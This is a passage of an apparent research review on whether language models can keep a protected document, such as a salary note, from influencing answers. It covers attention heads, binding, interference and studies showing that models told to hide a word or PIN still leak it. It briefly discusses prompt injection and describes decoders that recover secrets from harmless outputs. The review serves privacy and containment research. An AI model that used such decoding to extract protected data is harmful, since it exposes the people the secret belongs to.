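The retrieval score counts a head only when it attends to the same word that the model writes. It detects literal copying but misses a head that attends to "spring" in the salary note and makes "April" more likely. Because "April" doesn't appear in the note, that head would score zero no matter how much information it passed on.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, instead score a head by what it writes. For each position *j* in the context, they compute how much the head adds directly to the logit of the correct answer:

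contribution(j) = weight(j) × (u · W vⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the value vector at that position, W is the head's output matrix, and u is the vector the model uses to score the answer token. A head that attends strongly to the right passage can still contribute almost nothing if its output is nearly orthogonal to u. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that links a person named Yuki to the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki", while another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

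Some heads favor an answer wherever they look, perhaps because it is a common word. To exclude them, the method subtracts the contribution of an equally long stretch of other text:

score = Σ(needle) contribution(j) − (needle length / length of the rest) × Σ(rest) contribution(j)

In another illustration, a needle of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Scaled down to 12 tokens, that total is 0.23, and subtracting it from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5. The final score is an average over many prompts and answer tokens.

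Gema and colleagues tested the rankings on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require a model to understand the needle instead of matching its words. The table shows how closely Qwen3-8B's answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the researchers disabled the top heads from each ranking. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the ranking scores heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
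|---|---|---|
| By contribution to the answer's logit | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| By the older retrieval score, measured on literal copying | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| By the older retrieval score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The older score fails on NoLiMa because the attended word rarely matches the answer. Its highest average for any head was 0.97 on literal copying but 0.03 on NoLiMa.

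Gema and colleagues checked whether the result was circular, since removing heads that push towards the right answer would be expected to make that answer less likely. They disabled other heads that also contributed strongly to the answer, but mainly from text outside the needle, and performance barely changed. The damage therefore depends on where the heads get their information.

The heads also mattered on tests that were not used to choose them. Disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of the total, cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On BABILong, which asks where an object is after a series of movements, accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.20. The model still matched cities to countries, answered popular trivia questions and did simple arithmetic about as well as before.

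The advantage over older methods is less consistent elsewhere. Of six models from three families, five scored near zero on NoLiMa with 50 heads disabled, and Qwen3-32B fell to about 0.1. But in Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 or 50 heads did more damage when they were ranked by attention weights alone, with the same subtraction, than when they were ranked by the new score. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads chosen by the older retrieval score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

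These results complicate the idea of two separate routes. Disabling the heads that Gema and colleagues selected for non-literal retrieval also reduced literal retrieval in five of the six models, though by less. This may be because the heads work at different stages. In the models Feucht and colleagues studied, concept heads are mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while Gema and colleagues' top-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B are in the last fifth of the network. Late heads may help write an answer whichever way the model found it. But Gema and colleagues note that their score may favor late layers because it counts only what a head adds directly to the output.

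A score of 0.000 also does not establish noninterference. Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query with a fixed average, so the head no longer responds to the question but still copies a blend of the context. Changing the needle could therefore still change the logits, even if the model never gives the right answer.

### Distance from the question

The distance between a protected passage and the question affects which kind of copying can reach it. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) tested Mistral-7B and two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. When a question described a passage without sharing a word with it, the models found the passage 95% of the time at short range, but only 0% to 16% of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. They could still find distant passages that shared a distinctive word with the question.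 Gema and colleagues' NoLiMa prompts were only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so the two findings are compatible.

A very long prompt might therefore weaken leakage by meaning even without a barrier. An operator couldn't rely on this, because the note shares the word "billing" with the user's question and "Keller" with the memo. Oskin also found that a model can retrieve a distant passage from a description if it first writes the name of the thing described. A very long prompt would also make it harder for the model to retrieve a permitted document that used different words from the question.

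### Separating instructions from facts

In prompt injection, a web page contains both useful facts and an unwanted command, so the split that matters is instead between instructions and facts. If different heads retrieve each, an operator might disable the instruction heads while the model processes the page.

Feucht and colleagues found some support for such a division in Llama-2-7B. When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English translation prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. These heads changed only the task, whereas concept heads changed only the content. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* further divides the task-related heads into those that recognize which task a prompt demonstrates and those that learn it from the examples.

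The groups overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score by a wide margin. Translation examples are also very different from a hidden command to forward someone's email, and the experiments don't show that the same heads would pick up both. Even if the same heads did, disabling them everywhere would make the model worse at following the user's request. Disabling function-vector heads significantly damaged translation and the other tasks that depend on meaning. Like a separate penalty for each head, this split would also leave the facts in the salary note exposed.

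### Permitted and protected text use the same heads

Wu et al. and Gema et al. found, with different scores and in different models, that removing attention heads separates the use of context from the use of stored knowledge. Removing heads can also separate exact copying from copying by meaning, at least in the Llama models. None of these experiments tested the separation the office assistant needs, which is between two passages in the same prompt.

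The evidence they do provide is discouraging. The 50 heads that Gema and colleagues found with NoLiMa's needles were also essential for unrelated text in MuSiQue and BABILong. In the long-context Llama-2-7B, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that took part in retrieval in every context they tried. Such heads are useful to the model because they work on any passage, so they would presumably fetch "March" from the memo as readily as "spring" from the note.

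Individual heads also do several jobs. Oskin sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B into twelve types, such as reading the previous token or reading distant content. For the median head, the most common type accounted for only 23% of its attention, excluding attention to the few tokens that heads attend to when they have nothing to fetch. Attention shows only where a head reads, so a head with mixed attention might still write one kind of information. But few heads probably serve only one document or subject.

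The best argument for disabling heads is that the active heads change often. If the assistant uses one set of heads to fetch "March" and another to fetch "spring", an operator could disable only the second set. Software based on Lin and colleagues' procedure would run the model once, find which heads had read from the salary note, disable them and generate the token again. However, other heads can take over, and a disabled head may also have been reading the memo. The procedure also requires knowing which positions belong to the note. With that information, the software could instead block attention to the note in every head and still let them all read the memo.

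Knowing the kind of head could still be useful when combined with a source label. Suppose a company has licensed reports that its assistant may summarize but not quote. Software could stop the token heads from attending to those reports but let them read everything else, and leave the concept heads unrestricted. Nobody has reported testing this. It would probably reduce quotation without preventing it, because concept heads can also reproduce ordinary words exactly.

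## Whether a model can keep one item in its context apart from another

If the same attention heads retrieve facts from the project memo and the salary note, a learned barrier can separate the two only by controlling where those heads attend. The model has to retrieve one record without picking up anything from the one beside it. Experiments on lists of simple facts show that models can do this very precisely. They do it much less well when several records concern the same subject, as the memo and the note do.

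### Three ways to find a record

Suppose a prompt says "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and then asks who loves pie. To answer, the model must have linked Ann with pie and Pete with jam, which researchers call binding. Studies of lists with two or three pairs had concluded that models retrieve the answer by position: "pie" is in the second clause, so the answer is the person in the second clause. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this account breaks down for longer lists and that models combine three mechanisms:

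- The positional mechanism carries the number of the clause, here the second, and returns the person in that clause.
- The lexical mechanism carries the word from the question, "pie", and returns the person from the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer's own token, "Ann", and returns that token if it appears in the context.

The causal mask creates a need for the reflexive mechanism. "Ann" comes before "pie", so the vector at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, and a search for "pie" won't lead there. But the vector at "pie" can pick up a pointer to "Ann". When "pie" appears again in the question, the position of this second "pie" copies the pointer and passes it to the last position, which uses it to find "Ann".

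All three mechanisms give the same answer on an ordinary prompt. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of prompts like this one.

| | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Alternative prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

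They took the vector at the last position of the alternative run, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it at the same place in the original run. If the vector carries a position, here the second clause, the model should answer "jam". If it carries the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the swap had no effect.

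The model could also have answered "pie" because the vector already contained the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed "pie" in the alternative prompt to "cod", a word that isn't in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they made the swap at the same layer as before, but it did when they made the swap one layer later. At the earlier layer, the vector carried only a pointer, which had no matching word in the original prompt.

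### Sharp pointers and a blurred position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these swaps on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, including saying which box an object is in, and two did all ten tasks in the study. The results followed a consistent pattern. With 20 groups in the prompt, position almost fully determined the answer for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the model's behavior for the middle groups. Many of the other answers matched none of the three mechanisms and came from groups close to the one the inserted position indicated.

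The lexical and reflexive signals were much sharper. Each raised the score of a single group. A simple formula for the score of group *i* captures the difference:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centered on *p*, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the indicated group and 0 for every other group. The weights w₂ and w₃ vary with the indicated group's place in the list.

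Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to the small model Gemma-2-2B and tested it on combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* left out of the fitting. The formula's predicted probabilities scored 95% for similarity to the model's, where 100% means identical. Using position alone to predict the probabilities scored 44%, less than the 50% from treating every group as equally likely.

How much each sharp signal matters depends on word order. If the answer comes first in its group, as "Ann" does, removing the reflexive term cuts the agreement to 69%, while removing the lexical term barely changes it. If the answer comes last, the lexical term matters more. In the memo, "March" comes after "billing migration", so the model could use the lexical mechanism to answer a question about the date.

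The blurred position could cause errors when a barrier removes a record. When the inserted pointers indicated something that wasn't in the prompt, the model used position instead, and its answers spread over nearby groups. An assistant that had lost access to one employee's record might similarly report the salary from a nearby record instead of saying that it doesn't have that employee's salary.

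A barrier could make better use of the sharp signals. But in these lists each name and object belonged to only one group, whereas the memo and the note both contain "billing" and "Keller", so neither word identifies a single document.

### Several values for one subject

Psychologists use the term proactive interference for older memories that get in the way of recalling newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a classic test of it for language models. The prompt repeatedly updates the values of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", with updates to different categories mixed together. At the end, the model has to give the last value listed for each category, so it has little searching to do.

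Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates per category doubled, over a range from 3 to 400. It fell more slowly in larger models. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly the values just before the latest one, and with more updates they came from much further back. At the highest numbers of updates, models also gave more and more values that had never appeared.

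Prompt length doesn't explain the decline. Wang and Sun also kept the stream fixed and varied only how many of the 46 categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% for two categories to below 5% for all 46, although the longer answers may have contributed.

An instruction to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Models could also state correctly that the answer was at the end of the stream and still give the wrong one.

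Only one of Wang and Sun's prompts made a large difference. It inserted a fake exchange in which a user had already asked for the values and the assistant had answered. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the fake exchange works by making the model discount everything before it, so in the office prompt it would suppress the memo along with the note.

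Those tests ended in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, March 2026) reports results for 39 models on similar streams, where the models were asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. Every model did better on the first. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Of the wrong answers about the latest value, 56.1% were earlier values from the same category, and most of the rest gave no value. Only 0.2% were invented, which doesn't fit the rise in invented values that Wang and Sun saw.

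The two studies also differ on whether larger models do better. Wang and Sun found that size predicted how well a model resisted old values. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled first values, but only 6% for latest values, too little to distinguish from chance. They note that their sample had more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so total size overstates their capacity.

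The weakness also varies widely between models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values but 22 for latest. The gap suggests that training or design can remove much of the problem, since Opus 4.5's context also contained hundreds of competing values.

### Why the old value wins

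Chattaraj and Raj attribute the pattern to the causal mask. Every later token can read an early value, so early values have more chances to influence the computation. They also found that with 200 or more values per category, a model's accuracy on latest values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the stream. They interpret this as attention settling on either the early entries or the recent ones. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results and did not examine the models' attention.

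*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of open models. In its simplest test, a prompt repeatedly reassigns one variable and then asks for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length without reassignments. With reassignments, it made 333 errors, and 331 of them were old values of the right variable.

Guo and colleagues studied dialogues in which a user's preferences change. When a model answered with an old value, its vectors usually still contained the current one. On these questions, a probe trained on the final layer gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with between 3% and 7% when the probe's training labels were shuffled.

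Guo and colleagues measured how much of the attention on old and current values went to the old ones. In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, after they adjusted for prompt length.

To test whether this caused the errors, they renamed the variables in the earlier assignments of each failed prompt, leaving every value in place. Qwen answered the renamed prompts correctly. Copying the old values' keys from a successful run into a failed one restored 49% of the lost preference for the current value. Copying the current value's key instead strengthened the preference for the old value. This suggests that the errors arise mainly because old entries still match the question, rather than because the new entry is hard to find.

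Old values can win even if the current one is the best match. In the one-layer model that Guo and colleagues analyze, the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight. Suppose the current value scores 1 point higher than each of *k* old values. Its share of their combined attention is then

1 / (1 + k · e⁻¹)

or 0.73 with one old value, 0.48 with three and 0.25 with eight. This is the same softmax competition that lets a paraphrase leak, with several competitors instead of one. Three confidential emails that all put the migration in "spring" could therefore outweigh a memo that matches the question better than any of them.

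The studies don't agree on which old value a model is most likely to give by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that, with only three values per category, wrong answers about the latest value came mainly from the start of the stream. Guo and colleagues found that the most recent old value came up more often than chance, which fits Wang and Sun's results at light loads. The disagreement may come from differences in the tests, but it means that placing a protected document early or late in the prompt isn't a dependable way to reduce its influence.

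Guo and colleagues also corrected the errors by changing attention directly. They used a parser to locate the current and old values, then raised the attention scores at the current value's positions and lowered them at the old ones in selected heads, with the amount adjusted automatically for each prompt. In five models, accuracy rose from 5–47% to 81–95%, and at least 98% of already correct answers stayed correct. A fixed adjustment was less reliable, correcting only 13 of 491 old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B.

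These heads can evidently read one of several competing entries once software has marked the right positions, and the office software could mark them for the memo and the note.

### Influence that crosses from one person to another

In tests of binding and updating, the model has to retrieve a specific fact. When a request is more open, text in the context can shape the answer without the model retrieving any fact from it. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) first described this as semantic leakage in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* GPT-4o completed a man's job as "school bus driver" after being told that he liked yellow, and gave a man's favorite food as eucalyptus leaves after being told that he liked koalas.

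Gonen and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the completion of each prompt with the completion of a control prompt that omits the concept, such as "His favorite food is". A prompt scores 1 if mentioning koalas brings the completion closer in meaning to "koalas", 0 if it moves it further away, and 0.5 if there is no difference. The average, called the Leak-Rate, would be 50% without leakage. Across 13 models and three ways of measuring similarity, it ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the base versions. The Leak-Rate shows how often completions move toward the concept, but not how far they move.

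Small models leaked less in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025), which tested four Qwen2.5 models on the same prompts. On one similarity measure, the Leak-Rate was 69% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 75% for 1.5 billion, 83% for 3 billion and 75% for 7 billion. The two smallest models often gave the same continuation whatever color the prompt mentioned. Some of their apparent containment therefore came from making less use of the context, which would also reduce legitimate recall.

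One explanation for the koala answer is that the model draws a far-fetched conclusion about a person from the only fact it has about him. If so, a model that correctly binds each fact to its person should leak the fact only into answers about that person. Some of the original examples were already evidence against this explanation. In one, a Llama model was given the fact that John likes dolphins and generated text in which John's father was a marine biologist.

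*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, October 2026) tested this systematically with 246 concepts and prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models had Leak-Rates above 50%, and four leaked more when the names differed than when they matched. Most of these models could probably say which man liked koalas, but koalas still influenced what they wrote about Michael.

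Models similarly carried gender stereotypes over from a thing to a person mentioned with it. Chen and colleagues asked models to guess the gender of someone who had merely come across something associated with women, such as by walking past a cosmetics store. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for neutral prompts. Across concepts associated with women and with men, a passing encounter shifted the models' answers 73% as much as active involvement, such as shopping at the store.

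*The Intrusion Pathway*, which examined how irrelevant text disrupts answers to factual questions, offers a possible mechanism. It found that feed-forward networks add associated words to the vectors of irrelevant tokens, and that some attention heads carry content from those tokens to the last position. Nobody has traced the koala prompts this way, so the connection is a guess.

If a user asks the office assistant to write a friendly farewell message to Brandt, the note about Keller's raise might lead the assistant to mention money, even if it never confuses the two people. The effect may be weaker in practice, because the test prompts gave the model only a sentence or two to draw on. *Can You Keep a Secret?* studies the related case of a model instructed to hide the information.

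### Conditions that keep records apart

Models pick out a single record most reliably when each record has a distinct name. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight nouns, each paired with a different action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time, and an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was right 94.3%. The other 14 models, all with 7 billion parameters or fewer, scored between 11% and 69%.

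Even the weaker models often encoded the right pairing in their vectors. On the questions a model got wrong, a probe recovered the correct word about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight at random. In a related test, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the model's last vector toward the word the probe had found. This raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models, though it also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

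Having few records matters more than having a short prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler until they were as long as a list of 20 groups, the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms worked much as they did without padding. Filler between the groups also made little difference at first, but by 10,000 tokens the lexical signal had weakened and the positional signal had nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Agreement between the signals also helps. When the positional signal pointed to the same group as the lexical or reflexive signal, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that group's answer.

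Keeping competing text away from the question also helps. Guo and colleagues took dialogues that mentioned an old preference and explicitly called it outdated, and moved that mention closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value in 36.7% of its answers, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either arrangement. In the office prompt, the salary note is directly before the question, which is probably the worst place for it.

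Stronger models can ignore far more outdated values when the updates are simple. With 256 old values of one variable and brief reasoning, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Strong models still make many errors when they have to work out the current state from a long history. Guo and colleagues gave two newer models logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Nine of Claude's other 22 attempts reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the final state directly. An application can therefore avoid many of these errors by resolving the updates itself and giving the model only the current records.

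Models have more trouble with facts that apply only in part of a context. Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested pairings that held only inside a stated region of the prompt, and pairings that a later instruction replaced. When models answered these questions wrongly, probes recovered the right word only slightly more often than chance. Stating the rule in the prompt didn't help with replaced pairings. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 22% with the rule and 25% without it.

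Guo and colleagues found replaced values much easier to recover, perhaps because they used larger models and more natural dialogue. But their results don't cover facts limited to one region, and a barrier needs that kind of limit to make the salary note count only for payroll questions.

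## Whether telling a model to withhold information changes what it uses

The simplest way to make the salary note count only for payroll questions is to write that rule into the prompt. Studies of whether models obey such rules test three different claims:

- The information is present if the model's internal vectors contain it. Researchers usually test this with probes.
- The information is used if it influences the output. The test is to change or remove it and see whether the output probabilities change, which is also how noninterference works.
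- The information is recoverable if an observer can work it out from what the model writes. The test is to let someone guess.

Information that is recoverable from the output must have influenced it, and information that influenced the output must have been present somewhere in the model. Neither inference works in reverse. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) expresses the gaps with entropy, written H, which measures how much uncertainty about a fact Z remains after seeing something:

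H(Z | final vector) ≤ H(Z | logits) ≤ H(Z | top answer)

The model computes its logits from the final vector and picks its top answer from the logits, so each step can lose information but can't add any. For example, suppose Z is either 0 or 1, and the model always gives one word a logit of 0 and a second word a logit of Z − 2. The top answer is always the first word, so it doesn't reveal Z. But the second word has a probability of 12% when Z is 0 and 27% when Z is 1, so anyone who sees the probabilities, or samples enough answers, can work out Z.

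### A secret word in a story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was "violin". Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the second copy read one story and had up to 20 tries to name the secret word.

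The table gives the results for the seven models in the study. The middle column shows the results when the writer had a stronger instruction to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret.

| Model | Right story picked, "don't reveal" | Right story picked, "avoid all associations" | Exact word named under "don't reveal", out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 |
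| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 |

The secret word never appeared in any story, but when the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

With the stronger instruction, most scores fell far below 50%. Scores that low still reveal the secret, because reversing the reader's choices would make most of them correct. For GPT-5.4, this would turn 8.8% into 91.2%. The models were steering their stories away from the secret. Told to hide "patience", Opus described a man hurling plates and speeding down a highway. In this condition, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it chose a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse".

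Reversing the choices works only if the observer knows the writer was avoiding the word. When Holtzman and West told the readers to look for conspicuous absences, Grok 4 picked the right story 69.8% of the time and Opus 59.5%, but the other four models with results for this test stayed below 50%. Readers also named the exact word far less often under the stronger instruction, in 2 of 210 attempts compared with 45 of 210 under "don't reveal".

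Each percentage for picking a story comes from about 420 comparisons among only 15 stories, so one unusual story affects many comparisons, and the reported significance tests overstate the certainty. This matters most for GPT-5.4 and Gemini under "don't reveal", where the scores are only slightly below 50%. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other sets of 15 words, so its tendency may be real. But Opus and DeepSeek scored 43% and 50% when they read GPT-5.4's stories, so an outside observer could learn little from them.

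Since the researchers chose the secret words, a score far from 50% shows that the word influenced the story and that a reader could detect it. The instruction to keep the word secret changed how much it influenced the story. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the reader was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama 4, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Asking for secrecy lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and by 57 points for GPT-5.4. Opus scored 78% either way.

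Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend to the prompt better and write more varied stories, leaving more choices for the secret to influence.

Adding a decoy word to the prompt and telling the model to focus on that instead partly worked. Llama 4's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while a reader could match the decoy to its story 71% of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, the score for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. Sonnet showed little transfer. When readers tried to guess the words from 75 of these stories, they found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both in one story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that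 a model writes toward one concept at a time, though at those rates chance would produce only one or two stories with both.

Short jokes gave scores of 46% to 55%, so readers could not match them to secrets. Even so, the secret seems to have changed Opus's joke in most cases. With no secret, Opus told the same joke about a library all 15 times. When it was given a secret, it told that joke for only four of the 15 words and told the same joke about atoms for the other 11. An observer who knew Opus's usual joke could infer from the atoms joke that it was hiding something, but would get almost no clue to which word.

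Five-paragraph essays have a more fixed form than stories, and only Llama 4's essays clearly leaked. An answer about the date of the billing migration leaves even less room for choice, so the salary note would probably affect it less than it would affect a farewell speech for Brandt.

### Secret numbers

A model's output can also contain traces of a secret that no human reader would notice. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked for ten random even numbers. An observer with a copy of the model can calculate the probability of that exact list with each possible PIN in the prompt, and pick the PIN that makes the list most likely.

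With four possible PINs and a fifth option of no PIN, a single list was enough to identify the right option 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after Bhardwaj and colleagues removed every list that contained the PIN, the same digits in another order, or a number differing from it by one digit. Using about 20 lists filtered this way, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities.

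They also varied the wording of the instruction.

| Instruction to Qwen3-8B | Right option identified (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let it affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there is no password | 50.4% |
| Warning that an audit will check for leakage | 44.0% |

The stricter wordings removed much of the PIN's influence but never all of it. The signal disappeared only when the task left little room for the output to vary. When asked for integers from 1 to 10, the model wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and accuracy fell to 20%.

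This study also directly tested whether the PIN was present and whether the model used it. Probes read the PIN's first digit from Qwen's vectors with 97.8% accuracy, so the PIN was present. To test use, the researchers added a direction associated with a PIN to the vectors of a model without one, which raised detection of that PIN by up to 80 percentage points. Removing the direction from a model that had the PIN lowered detection by up to 50 points. These large effects appeared only in some middle layers, and the average over all the interventions was near zero. To recover the PIN, an observer needs the same model's weights, because scoring Qwen's lists with a different model worked much less well.

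An observer who sees only text can recover secrets from some commercial models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight commercial models refused every direct request for a secret number. But decoders trained on a model's answers to harmless requests recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. The decoders never beat chance on GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast when the secret had four or more digits.

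Fairoze and colleagues trace much of the leakage to models avoiding the secret. Suppose a model has to protect the digit 7 and, when asked for random digits, chooses evenly among the other nine. The chance that a particular one of those nine is missing from 40 digits is (8/9)⁴⁰, or about 0.9%, so a reader who sees no 7 can be fairly sure that 7 is the secret.

Across the eight models, stronger avoidance of this kind went with more leakage (rank correlation 0.95). A more emphatic instruction could also increase leakage. The decoder got 5.4% of Opus's digits right with a single terse line about confidentiality, below the 10% expected from guessing, and 64.3% with a long confidentiality policy.

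Stricter wording helped Qwen and hurt Opus. One reason may be that the stricter Qwen prompts mostly told the model to disregard the PIN, while a confidentiality policy stresses protecting it. Opus may also follow instructions more thoroughly, including where avoidance is visible. The effect occurs only when the prompt names a particular value as protected. A general instruction to be discreet gives the model no specific value to avoid, though a secret value could still influence the output in other ways.

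### Instructions that name the forbidden thing

Telling a model not to mention something requires naming it, which complicates experiments that look inside the model for traces of the forbidden idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, took their title from a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. They tested 17 concepts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and added different endings to the same request.

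| Added to "Describe an arctic environment." | Similarity of the output to the concept | Outputs that named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| "Include white bear in the description." | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| "Do not mention white bear." | 0.284 | 0% |
| A ban on a description of the bear, without its name | 0.282 | 0% |
| "Do not mention flowers." | 0.299 | 12.3% |

At layer 4, probes reading the tokens associated with the forbidden concept scored 0.88 on average when the prompt banned the concept and 0.07 when the prompt left it out. But the score was already 0.80 at layer 0, and exactly the same when the prompt asked for the concept. Layer 0 comes before any attention, so a probe there can only be detecting the words "white bear" in the prompt. From layer 8 on, scores were slightly lower for a ban than for a request.

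The ban that described the bear without naming it is a better test. Its average score across layers was 0.55, compared with 0.14 with no mention and 0.77 with a request. So the model represents a concept that the prompt describes but doesn't name, which supports the claim that the information is present. This is unsurprising, because the prompt contains a description of the concept.

The attention results are weaker evidence. On average, a ban drew less attention to the concept's words than a request did (about 0.010 of the attention compared with 0.012), although Ramnauth and Scassellati had expected a ban to draw attention to them. Banning the concept also didn't draw significantly more attention to its words than banning something unrelated did (p = .55), but that comparison had only seven cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

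Some heads attended more to the forbidden words under a ban than under a request. For one head in layer 14, the share of attention on those words was 0.068 higher. But the words come at the end of the ban and near the start of the request, and heads can be sensitive to position, so position may explain the difference. The heads reported as differing most between the related and unrelated bans had p-values between 0.004 and 0.016. With 1,024 heads, chance alone would produce several p-values that low.

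The outputs also don't show that the forbidden concept had a particular influence on them. They were closer to "white bear" after a ban on it than with no ban, but only by 0.012. They were closer still after a ban on flowers, so the small rise may come from adding any ban. The zeros in the table may also be misleading, because the study excluded outputs that broke the ban from its analysis of bans. The "do not mention" row has 375 outputs, while most others have 408. If the 33 missing outputs named the concept, the instruction was only slightly better than saying nothing. Ramnauth and Scassellati argue that the forbidden concept keeps influencing what the model writes, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish the causal role of the concept's internal representation.

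Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, make the stronger claim that "do not mention X" can make X more likely. They measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models, with up to 1,024 tokens of other text after the instruction. In most models, the word was more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. In GPT-OSS-20B, the effect was small or reversed. Typically, 15 to 20 attention heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rise.

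Contextual entrainment, which makes even a random word more likely once it has appeared in the context, could explain much of this. Mann and colleagues' neutral prompts left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of banning the word from the effect of mentioning it.

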